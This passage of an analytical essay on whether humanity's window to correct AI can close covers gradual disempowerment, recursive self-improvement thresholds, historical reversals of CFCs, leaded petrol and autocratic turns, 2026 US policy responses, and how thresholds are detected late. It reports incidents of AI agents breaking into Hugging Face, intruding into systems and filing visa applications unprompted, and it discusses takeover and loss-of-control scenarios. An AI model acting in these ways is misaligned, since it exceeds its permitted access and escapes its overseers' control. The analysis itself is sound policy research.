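The argument also depends on people being able to use one institution to protect themselves from another. Voters can use the state to restrain companies, and people with their own incomes can pay for parties, newspapers and lawsuits that restrain the state. If AI takes over most paid work, people lose some of the money they use to defend their political position, and the owners of AI gain it. As the state becomes less responsive to them, it does less to protect their place in the economy. This feedback distinguishes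 gradual disempowerment from ordinary unemployment, because the institutions that might repair a loss in one area are also getting weaker.

### Does the argument hold?

Whether the window closes depends first on whether AI replaces people or only takes over some of their tasks. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps differences of opinion about AI risk, lists this among the disputed points. People who expect human jobs to survive argue that complex work will still need human review, and that ageing populations will leave many jobs unfilled anyway. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. If he is right, institutions will still need people, though perhaps fewer.

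Even if AI replaces most workers, governments might keep serving people they no longer need. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, supports the pessimistic view by comparing a future AI economy with Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, which live largely off oil. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia. The Saudi state spends a lot of oil money on its citizens while giving them little political say. Norway also earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. These cases suggest that people can live comfortably while losing influence or never gaining it, and that strong institutions may survive if they are in place before the money arrives.

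*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, responds that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedy has to be political. Humans probably will keep those formal powers, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about what the powers will achieve once AI companies fund political parties and ministries can't run without the companies' products. Neither side has good evidence on how much influence votes retain when voters' work no longer matters.

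Some critics expect a technical solution. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction, would solve this sort of problem. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that larger collective forces, such as national rivalry, already drive much of AI development and that the people involved are partly deluding themselves about how much they control. Corrigibility also doesn't determine who can correct the system. In the welfare case, an AI system that accepts every correction from the agency may still give nothing to the families it wrongly refused.

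*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, raises the objection most relevant to the window. It argues that because gradual disempowerment is slower than a takeover by AI or a coup by people who use AI, people will understand it much better as it begins and, with help from powerful AI, can respond more effectively than they could today. A takeover or coup might become obvious only when it was too late to respond. The reply adds that well-designed AI might make better decisions than selfish or incompetent people do, so handing over some decisions could increase people's effective control.

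This is a good answer if the loss is smooth throughout. If it involves hysteresis, the reversal needed grows while people are learning about the problem, and those who would have to carry it out are losing influence. Nobody has shown that whole societies behave like this, though. Believers in gradual disempowerment still have to explain why decades of visible decline would produce no adequate response.

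They also have to show that the loss would be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment, which requires both a loss of meaningful influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post about the original paper, thinks power is more likely to be concentrated among a few people than lost by everyone, but agrees that some present safeguards would be hard to regain once lost, because of the feedback between institutions.

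*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to estimate when the loss would happen. It simulates governments that hand more and more decisions to artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work. Each crisis uses up money and expert staff, so the ability to govern without AI shrinks until it falls below a critical level, after which rebuilding it costs more than any institution will pay. The simulated governments reach that level in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people can contest decisions and some attention is reserved for long-term problems. This is a speculative, single-author workshop paper about a world around 2049, and it gives no reason to expect the same timing in reality.

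### An abrupt change inside a laboratory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI, expect the decisive change to be much less gradual. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they compare AI with nuclear fission. Whether a chain reaction grows depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. At an average of 0.99, a thousand neutrons die out almost completely after a thousand generations, while at 1.01 they become about 21 million. Nothing about the individual neutrons has changed, and someone who watched only the average would see a rise of 0.02.

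*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* finds a similar effect in primates. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger, and our ancestors' brains grew by small steps. Yet the result was a species that could reach the moon. The paper argues that an observer who looked only at the brains would have had trouble locating the threshold. AI might cross a comparable threshold when it can automate all of AI research. That could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. This might happen quietly in a laboratory, with no earlier disaster to alert anyone.

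The brain comparison shows that such thresholds can exist, but it is poor evidence about when AI will reach one. The two authors calculate that models became roughly a thousand times larger between GPT-2 and GPT-4, using an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. AI has therefore already been through several increases as large as the one between chimpanzee and human brains. They admit that they don't know which quantity matters or how near the threshold is.

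The fission comparison also suggests there could be some warning. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to another, and the size of each is the size of the previous one multiplied by a constant factor. If the factor is 0.5, the improvements add up to twice the first one. At 0.9 they add up to ten times the first, and at 0.99 to a hundred times. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. A company whose factor rose slowly towards 1 would see its total gains grow sharply before it got there. If a single new model raised the factor from 0.7 to 1.1, nobody would get that warning, and people outside the company might not get it in either case.

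The evidence on self-improvement so far is mixed, and much of it is private. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a blog post that reviews the debate, describes a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but it used the company's internal measure of ability and data that outsiders can't see. The post also summarises the technology writer Ramez Naam, who argues from OpenAI's data that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and who sees no acceleration in AI progress overall. Both could be partly right, since METR looked at only one company.

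Yudkowsky and Soares see an abrupt threshold as a reason to act sooner. Their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on one, because they expect the same outcome if AI improves slowly until it surpasses people.

### Time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly.

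*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. If this is right, there will be many chances for correction. A hospital can refuse to buy a system, a regulator can restrict its use, and an employer can keep a person in charge of the final decision. Self-improvement wouldn't remove these limits, because a model can't overcome an external obstacle by improving its own design.

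However, the theory doesn't account for weak institutions. Slow adoption gives a society time, but that time helps only if someone uses it, and institutions that are slow to adopt AI may be equally slow to correct it. The guide's own example of slow change is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument from slow adoption covers jobs and the economy but not misuse. As they pointed out in May 2026, an attacker can use a new model without waiting for organisations to reorganise. Since their original essay, they have relied on resilience to counter misuse, which means improving society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software.

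Like Barnett, they think cheaper training could break a system of control that depends on keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. He concludes that governments should protect the conditions for such control while those conditions last, but they conclude that governments shouldn't rely on it. They also claim that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, whereas Barnett's whole regime depends on chips being one.

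The disagreement is partly about what to stop. Access to chips limits who can train the most advanced model first, but it is much less of an obstacle to a rival who trains a similar one later. At the rates of algorithmic progress above, a rival who waits six months would need 58 per cent of the original computation at the slow rate and 13 per cent at the fast one. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan if the leading companies keep training new models and governments only try to stop those models from spreading. Under Barnett's ban, the leaders would stop too, so rivals would have no new models to catch up with, though algorithmic progress would still weaken the limit over time.

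Narayanan's position on abrupt change seems to have shifted. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize a May 2025 essay as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes future impacts very different from past ones, though that prospect didn't worry him much.

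Two months later, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI research its model Claude leads. By the company's own ratings, the share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Narayanan doesn't expect a sudden change even if the share approaches 100 per cent. When AI took over nearly all the coding at many software companies, they released products only moderately faster and still needed engineers. He makes an exception for fully closed self-improvement, where no people remain to oversee the process. He thinks human control over AI could break down at that point, and he considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than computation.

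That brings him closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on where a sharp threshold might lie, although he still doubts that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Slow business adoption is evidence about how fast AI changes the economy, but it provides very little evidence about how much of the research inside an AI company still needs a person.

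## Can a closed window open again?

Barnett rates only four of his fifteen pathways as reversible, and three of the four are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to admit inspectors, and a lack of will to punish violations. Obstacles like these can disappear quickly. Governments sometimes pass a reform that none of them would discuss a year earlier, so observers can easily mistake a period of inaction for a closed window.

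### Why reforms come in bursts

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy, and in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he explained the timing of reform by three mostly independent processes. Officials start to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists work out proposals, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians will support. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, and it rarely stays open for long. It may close because the public loses interest, supporters lose office, nobody has a proposal ready, or officials have done something and feel that they have dealt with the problem.

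A policy window is usually much shorter than the window for correction, which lasts as long as the reform would still work. Suppose a scandal over refused housing claims gives ministers six months to ban the welfare agency's AI system. If they miss the chance, another scandal may give them a second one three years later, and the ban will still work if the agency has kept enough caseworkers. A missed policy window is therefore a point of no return only if no other opens in time.

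Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontology to describe long stability broken by short bursts of change. They argued that policy stays stable while a small group of officials, companies and experts controls a subject and the public thinks well of it. Critics break that control by changing how people see the subject and by taking it to courts, other committees or state governments. Attention then attracts more attention. One of their main examples is American nuclear power, which a single federal agency both promoted and regulated until the 1970s. Critics took their case to safety hearings, courts and state regulators, and utilities stopped ordering new reactors in 1978, the year before the industry's best-known crisis, the accident at Three Mile Island.

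Neither theory implies that a burst of change will go in the right direction or come soon enough. Both also come from a country where people can take a complaint to many independent places. Those places are the sources of new political will, and they would have to disappear before Alfour's soft point of no return was reached.

### Three technologies that governments partly reversed

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required them to halve the main CFCs. Amendments then required rich countries to stop producing them by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. A 1997 study for Environment Canada put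 the protocol's worldwide cost at 235 billion dollars up to 2060, about half the estimated benefit. Ending production took about 23 years, but CFCs stay in the air for decades. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, Antarctic ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level only around 2066, nearly 80 years after the protocol was signed. Many of the replacement gases also turned out to warm the climate, so governments had to agree to cut those too.

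Leaded petrol took longer to correct, even though the warnings came sooner. Collingridge counted lead among the harms that nobody could have foreseen in 1908. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and by 1925, after workers had died at a plant in New Jersey, public health scientists were telling the Surgeon General that it might slowly poison the general public. The government let sales continue and ordered the first reductions only in 1973. New cars soon needed unleaded fuel anyway, because lead ruins catalytic converters. The Environmental Protection Agency expected its sharpest cut, in 1985, to cost refiners roughly half a billion dollars a year and bring benefits several times as large. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

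The children who breathed the lead fumes did not recover their health. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million living Americans had been exposed to harmful levels of lead in early childhood. A lack of will delayed action for half a century, even though some scientists already knew of the danger.

Australia is trying to reverse part of children's use of social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, compares surveys from before the law took effect and about three months after. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but 81.5 per cent still used these platforms, with or without an account. In a separate study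 of 408 adolescents, described in Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85 per cent of under-16s still used them.

Much of the problem seems to be enforcement. Half of the children who still had accounts told eSafety that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said it had estimated their age wrongly. Some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026), an article in the Australian church magazine Insights, reports that Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September 2026. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reports that the law also faces a High Court challenge on the grounds that it violates the right to political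 communication.

The eSafety surveys also found drawbacks for families. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent, and children used messaging services and online games more often. The most hopeful result is that the share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent. If children join mainly because their friends have joined, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies, this belief helps keep the platforms entrenched. Three months is too short to tell whether the share will keep falling, and the law doesn't apply to people who had already turned 16.

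### How often do countries recover from autocratic turns?

These cases can't show how often reversal succeeds, because governments at least attempted one in all three. For political systems, researchers have tried to count the failures too. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses an index from the V-Dem research project that scores countries from 0 to 1 on how democratic their elections and political freedoms are. An autocratic turn starts when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in a single year, regains 0.10 over five years, or stays roughly flat for five years. If a substantial democratic recovery starts within five years of the end of the decline, the paper treats the decline and recovery as one episode, now usually called a U-turn.

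They found 98 such episodes between 1900 and 2022, which is 48 per cent of the 204 finished autocratic turns, or 40 per cent if the 40 turns still under way count as failures. In 93 per cent of the episodes, the country ended up about as democratic as before or more so. The journal version, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), uses data up to 2023 and puts the share of turns that were reversed at 52 per cent, and at 73 per cent for the last 30 years.

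The recent figure is probably too optimistic because it counts only finished turns, which include quick recoveries but leave out long declines that are still under way. In the earlier version, 32 of the 46 turns that had finished since the mid-1990s became U-turns, or 70 per cent. If none of the 40 unfinished turns were reversed, the share would be only 37 per cent.

The five-year rule also produces odd results. Argentina's military took power in 1966, and elections returned in 1973. This counts as a U-turn even though the army seized power again in 1976. The democracy that followed in 1983 has lasted, but it doesn't count because six years separated the end of the decline from the start of the recovery.

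Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, object that a country can make a "democratic" U-turn without being a democracy before or after it. They found that 36 of the 68 episodes that returned countries to roughly their old score were of this kind. Of the countries that did return to democracy after 1994, nearly 90 per cent failed to keep their new level for five years. The paper's case counts and percentages don't quite match, but the mismatch is far too small to change the conclusion.

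An election can reopen a window without giving the winners everything they need to use it, partly because people whom the old government appointed stay in office. When Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, its allies still controlled the Constitutional Tribunal, and a president allied with the party could veto reforms. The new government could follow the rules and wait, or break them and damage the rule of law it wanted to restore.

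Still, democratic breakdown is a real threshold, but many countries have recovered from it. Nord and Lindberg (2025) looked only at autocratic turns that began in democracies. Democracy broke down in about 80 per cent of them, but 46 per cent were later reversed.

### Did the incidents of 2026 open a window?

By the autumn of 2026, the United States had most of the conditions for a policy window on AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had found intrusions by its own systems. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, by the AI auditor Anna August (2026), describes the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build a mechanism for a possible future pause. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside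 evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and international cooperation. The same day, the journalist Jim VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that public anger about AI might force changes of mind that had been "unthinkable two months ago".

November's election provided better evidence than a columnist's impression. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined two subjects, so we can't tell how many voters were worried about losing control of AI and how many about their electricity bills.

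Most of the response so far consists of statements and promises. The table shows where it stood in early December 2026.

| Response | What it offers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | A request for a pause mechanism | Nobody |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators | Anthropic |
| US–China dialogue, September | Talks and a channel for AI incidents | Neither side against the other |
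| White House accord, September | Internal controls, outside auditors, board committees | The companies that signed it |
| Federal task force, October | Recommendations within 120 days | Nobody, unless the government adopts them |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House | Audits and incident reports | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| California and New York laws | Published safety plans and incident reports | State attorneys general, through fines |
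| Local votes, November | Restrictions on data centres | State and local authorities |

The most prominent of these promises is the accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also said they would "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates make the promises easier to check, but the companies face no stated penalty for missing a deadline.

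Outside auditors may supply information, one of the four things that Rosenbacke and colleagues say institutional control requires, but the accord gives nobody outside the companies the authority to stop a system. The industry may even set the standards itself, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government might let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. Developers also chose to pause some of their own training in 2026.

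In October, Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, raised the possibility of mandatory incident reports. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he cited an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications to the State Department as a reason to consider them. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said. That responsibility becomes an enforceable duty only if Congress or an agency with the legal power to do so makes it one.

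The binding rules on advanced AI come mainly from the states. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027, but both passed before the summer's incidents. This fits Kingdon's theory that proposals usually exist before the crisis that makes them popular. So far, the incidents have mostly changed the prospects of existing proposals.

The federal government had been trying to weaken such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the dispute. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Within weeks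 of the election, one of its sponsors announced a version that would let stricter state laws survive, though she hadn't yet released the full text.

Another federal proposal would limit state rules for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, who objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The technology industry replies that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. That is a fair complaint, but reformers can also turn to state governments when Congress is stuck, and Baumgartner and Jones found that reform often depends on having such an alternative.

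Congress may well stay deadlocked. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) gives the Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

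Progress may come first on chips, for a reason that has little to do with AI escaping control. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset led members of both parties to push for tighter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Barnett's regime requires tracking chips, and tighter export controls could make that easier. But controls aimed at keeping chips from China might make China less willing to admit inspectors.

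In Europe, the legal duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems won't apply until December 2027, and Anna August notes that it excludes near misses. The US–China dialogue is at an even earlier stage. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to talk and to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could help them avoid misunderstandings but doesn't limit what either may build.

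The incidents have opened a policy window, but by early December they had not produced a binding national limit on advanced AI in the United States. If politicians treat the accord as the solution, it could help close the window.

### What the earlier reversals depended on

A sceptic can accept this history and still doubt that it applies to AI. Governments that banned CFCs and leaded petrol could shut the factories and refineries that made them. Autocrats who lost power had depended on soldiers who could refuse orders, workers who could strike and taxpayers who could withhold money. Advanced AI might remove both advantages, because people can copy software endlessly and a government that runs on AI needs fewer people.

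The point about physical withdrawal applies to only some of Barnett's pathways. Governments can still close a data centre, seize chips or order a company to switch off a model that runs on its own servers. They have no such power over leaked models or algorithmic progress. CFCs at least break down eventually, and scientists can detect them from far away. In 2018, air measurements showed that someone was producing a banned CFC again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The history of CFCs gives little reason for optimism here, because a secret training run on a few chips would leave no trace in the air.

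The sceptic's other point, about people's leverage, applies to dependence on AI, company influence and gradual disempowerment. It is mostly a warning about the future, because governments in 2026 still need voters, staff and taxpayers, and the AI companies still need the employees who signed the July letter. If AI replaced most of these people, a country trying to make a U-turn would lack the strikes, defections and mass protests that helped earlier U-turns succeed. It might not get help from abroad either. Many of the U-turns of the 1940s happened because Allied armies drove out an occupier, but if every major power depended on AI in the same way, there would be no unaffected outsiders to help.

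But workers' leverage explains little about the Montreal Protocol. Rulers and company owners needed the ozone layer too, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. A government that no longer needed its workers would still have a selfish reason to restrict an AI system that might attack it, but much less reason to let families appeal when an AI system wrongly refused them housing.

States' refusal to admit inspectors and unwillingness to punish violations are more ordinary political obstacles. Past policy windows are still a reasonable guide to how these might change, provided they change before training becomes cheap enough to make inspections useless.

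## Why are thresholds so often recognised only afterwards?

Governments are unlikely to notice the day training becomes cheap enough to defeat inspections. They will probably find out months or years later, if at all. This delay is a recognition lag, the time between a system crossing a threshold and observers being able to justify saying so. It has at least four causes. The boundary may be vague, the description may depend on later events, noise may hide the change, or the observers may change along with what they observe. More data would help with only some of these.

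### Is there a line to cross?

Suppose the welfare agency has 400 caseworkers who can decide claims without AI, and that this is enough to take the work back. One resignation can't make the difference, so 399 are also enough, and so are 398. Repeating this step 400 times leads to the conclusion that an agency with no caseworkers can take the work back. This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. In the original, one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap and adding a grain never makes the difference, so a million grains don't make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that the argument works equally well in reverse. If an agency with no caseworkers can't take the work back, and adding one never makes the difference, then 400 aren't enough.

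Most philosophers think that one of the steps must fail, but they disagree about why. Many think there is no fact about which resignation makes the difference. Supervaluationists, for instance, consider every reasonable way of making "enough caseworkers" precise, such as drawing the line at 150 or at 151. Each way sets a smallest number that is enough, so it is true that there is such a number, but it is not true of any particular number that it is the smallest. Diana Raffman holds that competent speakers can stop applying a vague word at different points without any of them making a mistake.

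Timothy Williamson thinks that there is an exact line and that we cannot know where it is. The way people use a word fixes its boundary, he argues, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he attributes our ignorance to small differences in how people might have used the word, even if the facts about the object were the same. An auditor could know everything about the agency's 150 caseworkers and still not know whether they were "enough", because if people had used the word slightly more strictly, she would have made the same judgement and been wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even supporters of this theory admit that it is hard to believe. Critics also find some of his arguments against rival theories question-begging, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Sorites Paradox*.

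The agency doesn't need to settle this dispute. On either view, counting caseworkers more carefully won't reveal the line, so somebody has to choose one, such as 150 caseworkers who have each decided at least twenty claims without AI in the past year. The choice is partly arbitrary, but anyone can then check which side the agency is on. AI companies make a similar choice when they write down capability thresholds in advance.

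Vagueness can also make people feel that they missed a threshold. Raffman describes a "backward spread" in how people classify a series of nearly identical cases. Suppose a minister reviews the agency every month and calls it able to cope with 170 caseworkers, then 165, then 160. At 155 she changes her mind, and is now inclined to say that 160 and 165 were also too few. It seems to her that the agency crossed the line months ago without her noticing, even though she has learned nothing new about those months. Critics complain that this is only psychology and leaves the paradox unsolved. They may be right, but the account can still help explain why people feel they missed a threshold.

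### How far past the line must a system be?

Even if a threshold is an exact line, our knowledge of it can be inexact. Williamson's margin-for-error principle is roughly that someone with inexact knowledge knows a thing only if it would still be true in slightly different cases. *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, by Dutant, illustrates this with a man whose estimate of a tree's height may be off by an inch either way. If the tree is 100 inches tall, he can't know that it isn't 101, because he could easily have made the same judgement about a 101-inch tree.

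Suppose the agency measures its dependence on AI from 0 to 100 and sets the line at 60, and its auditor's estimates can be wrong by up to 5 units. If the true value is 62, then for all she can tell it might be 57. By Williamson's principle, she can know the line has been crossed only when the true value reaches 65. If dependence rises by one unit a month, it reaches 65 five months after the crossing.

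To know that she knows, she needs a second margin, so the true value has to reach 70. A third level of knowledge requires 75. Something similar happens in organisations. An auditor may know that the agency has crossed the line and still hold back her report because she isn't sure that her evidence counts as knowledge.

Dutant thinks the margin should apply to the estimate instead of the true value. If errors never exceed 5 units, an estimate of 65 guarantees that the true value is at least 60. An auditor who gets that estimate knows that the agency has crossed the line, even if the true value is only 61. An unlucky auditor could still get an estimate of 64 when the true value is 69. An auditor could therefore first know that the line has been crossed at any true value between 60 and 70. To know that she knows, she needs a further margin only if she can be wrong about her own estimate, and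 she may not need one if the figure is written down in front of her.

Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that Williamson's argument fails when the quantity could not easily have had a different value. This is good reason to doubt that the principle covers all inexact knowledge, but the objection hardly applies to the agency, whose dependence on AI changes every month.

The five-unit margin comes from measurement error, so a more accurate measure would shrink it. By Williamson's principle, an auditor whose errors never exceed 1 unit would know after one month that the line had been crossed. But no measure, however accurate, could determine where she should put the line.

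### Descriptions that depend on the future

In May 1618, a well-informed writer in Prague could have recorded that Protestant nobles had thrown the emperor's officials out of a castle window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the fighting would last. The philosopher Arthur Danto called descriptions like the second one narrative sentences, which describe an event by referring to a later one. *What did Danto show?* recounts his thought experiment about an Ideal Chronicler, who knows every event as it happens and writes it down. Danto argued that even this perfect record would be deficient as history, because the Chronicler doesn't know the future.

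"The point of no return" is only sometimes a description of this kind. If a contractor wipes the only copy of the agency's records, the Chronicler can write the same day that the agency can no longer work out whom to repay. In the tipping model, a Chronicler who knew the equation could record at once that the healthy state had disappeared. But a rescue can still succeed for a while after that, so whether "the agency has passed its point of no return" is true might depend on what some later government does.

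Under the stricter definition, a threshold has been crossed when the correction is no longer feasible for anyone able to attempt it. This helps because it depends on what people could do rather than what they will do, but "anyone" still includes future ministers with budgets not yet approved and tools not yet invented. A narrower claim is easier to judge, for example that the agency's present managers could return the work to caseworkers within two years for 10 million. This forecast could still be wrong, but people can assess it now.

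Political scientists face a similar problem with critical junctures, periods in which institutions seem open to change. Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) defines one as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect a given outcome than before or after. Because the definition depends partly on what comes after, people living through such a period can't be sure they are in one. They also can't generalise from one institution to another, because a critical juncture for a country's party system may not affect its type of government.

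Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish critical junctures from tipping points. They argue that when a cause builds up slowly, the outcome becomes steadily more likely, and there is no short period in which choices matter much more than usual. The window for correcting AI governance could close this way, and historians may then be unable to identify a decisive year.

An event's importance can be unclear at the time even when its date is exact. Arthur, the economist who developed the model of competing technologies, imagined drivers on an island gradually settling on one side of the road through many small accidents. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that powerful people often decide such conventions. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests later spread the French standard to Germany, Poland and much of the rest of Europe. The Chronicler could have recorded the Paris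 rule in 1794, but not that it would become the standard across much of Europe.

They suggest a score for comparing rival claims about which juncture mattered most. It rises with the change in the outcome's probability and with how long the effect lasts relative to the juncture. By their formula, raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.6 counts about seven times as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, before accounting for duration. They mean the score as an aid to thinking and don't expect historians to calculate it. Nobody could calculate it during a juncture, because one of its terms is the time that passes before the outcome.

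Capoccia and Kelemen's most useful advice is to study near misses, crises in which change was possible but the old arrangement survived. Researchers usually overlook these because they start from a change they know happened and look back for its origin. Capoccia and Kelemen want them to reconstruct the situation as people saw it at the time, including the options they considered and rejected. Governments could make this easier for researchers studying AI governance by recording now which options they reject and why.

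### How long does noise hide a change?

The agency can avoid both problems and still notice a decline late. Suppose it tests its caseworkers every month by having them decide a batch of old claims without AI. Their monthly scores average 80, with a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds fall between 76 and 84. Then their true average drops to 76. A score of 75 on the next test would be only weak evidence of the drop, because caseworkers whose average was still 80 would score 75 or less about one month in nine.

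The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from many such results. Each month the agency subtracts the score from 78, the midpoint between the old average and the new one, and adds the difference to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the agency resets it to zero. An average month before the drop takes 2 points off the total, which keeps it low, while an average month after the drop adds 2 points. The agency raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit set in advance.

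With a limit of 12, the alarm comes about six months after the drop, but the total also reaches 12 by chance about once every ten years when nothing is wrong. A limit of 21 reduces false alarms to about one a century, but the agency then needs about eleven months to detect a real drop.

A standard formula describes this trade-off to a first approximation:

average delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ (½ × shift²)

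The shift is the size of the drop in standard deviations, and both times are in months. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed amount to the delay, about 4.6 months for a drop of one standard deviation. Halving the drop quadruples the delay. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, so the table also gives results from a closer approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. For the smaller drop, the agency uses 79 as the midpoint and adjusts the limit.

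| Average time between false alarms | Calculation | Delay for a drop of 4 points | Delay for a drop of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | First approximation | 10 months | 38 months |
| 10 years | Closer approximation | 6 months | 16 months |
| 100 years | First approximation | 14 months | 57 months |
| 100 years | Closer approximation | 11 months | 32 months |

At these settings, halving the drop makes the delay two and a half to three times as long, rather than four. That is still a serious problem for anyone watching for a slow decline. If the cost of returning to caseworkers doubles every year, it grows two and a half times in 16 months and more than six times in 32. A ministry that refuses to risk a false alarm therefore makes going back more expensive. The calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the drop is sudden, the old average is known and one month's luck doesn't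 carry over into the next.

Sometimes the data are there but nobody understands them, as with the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May 2026.

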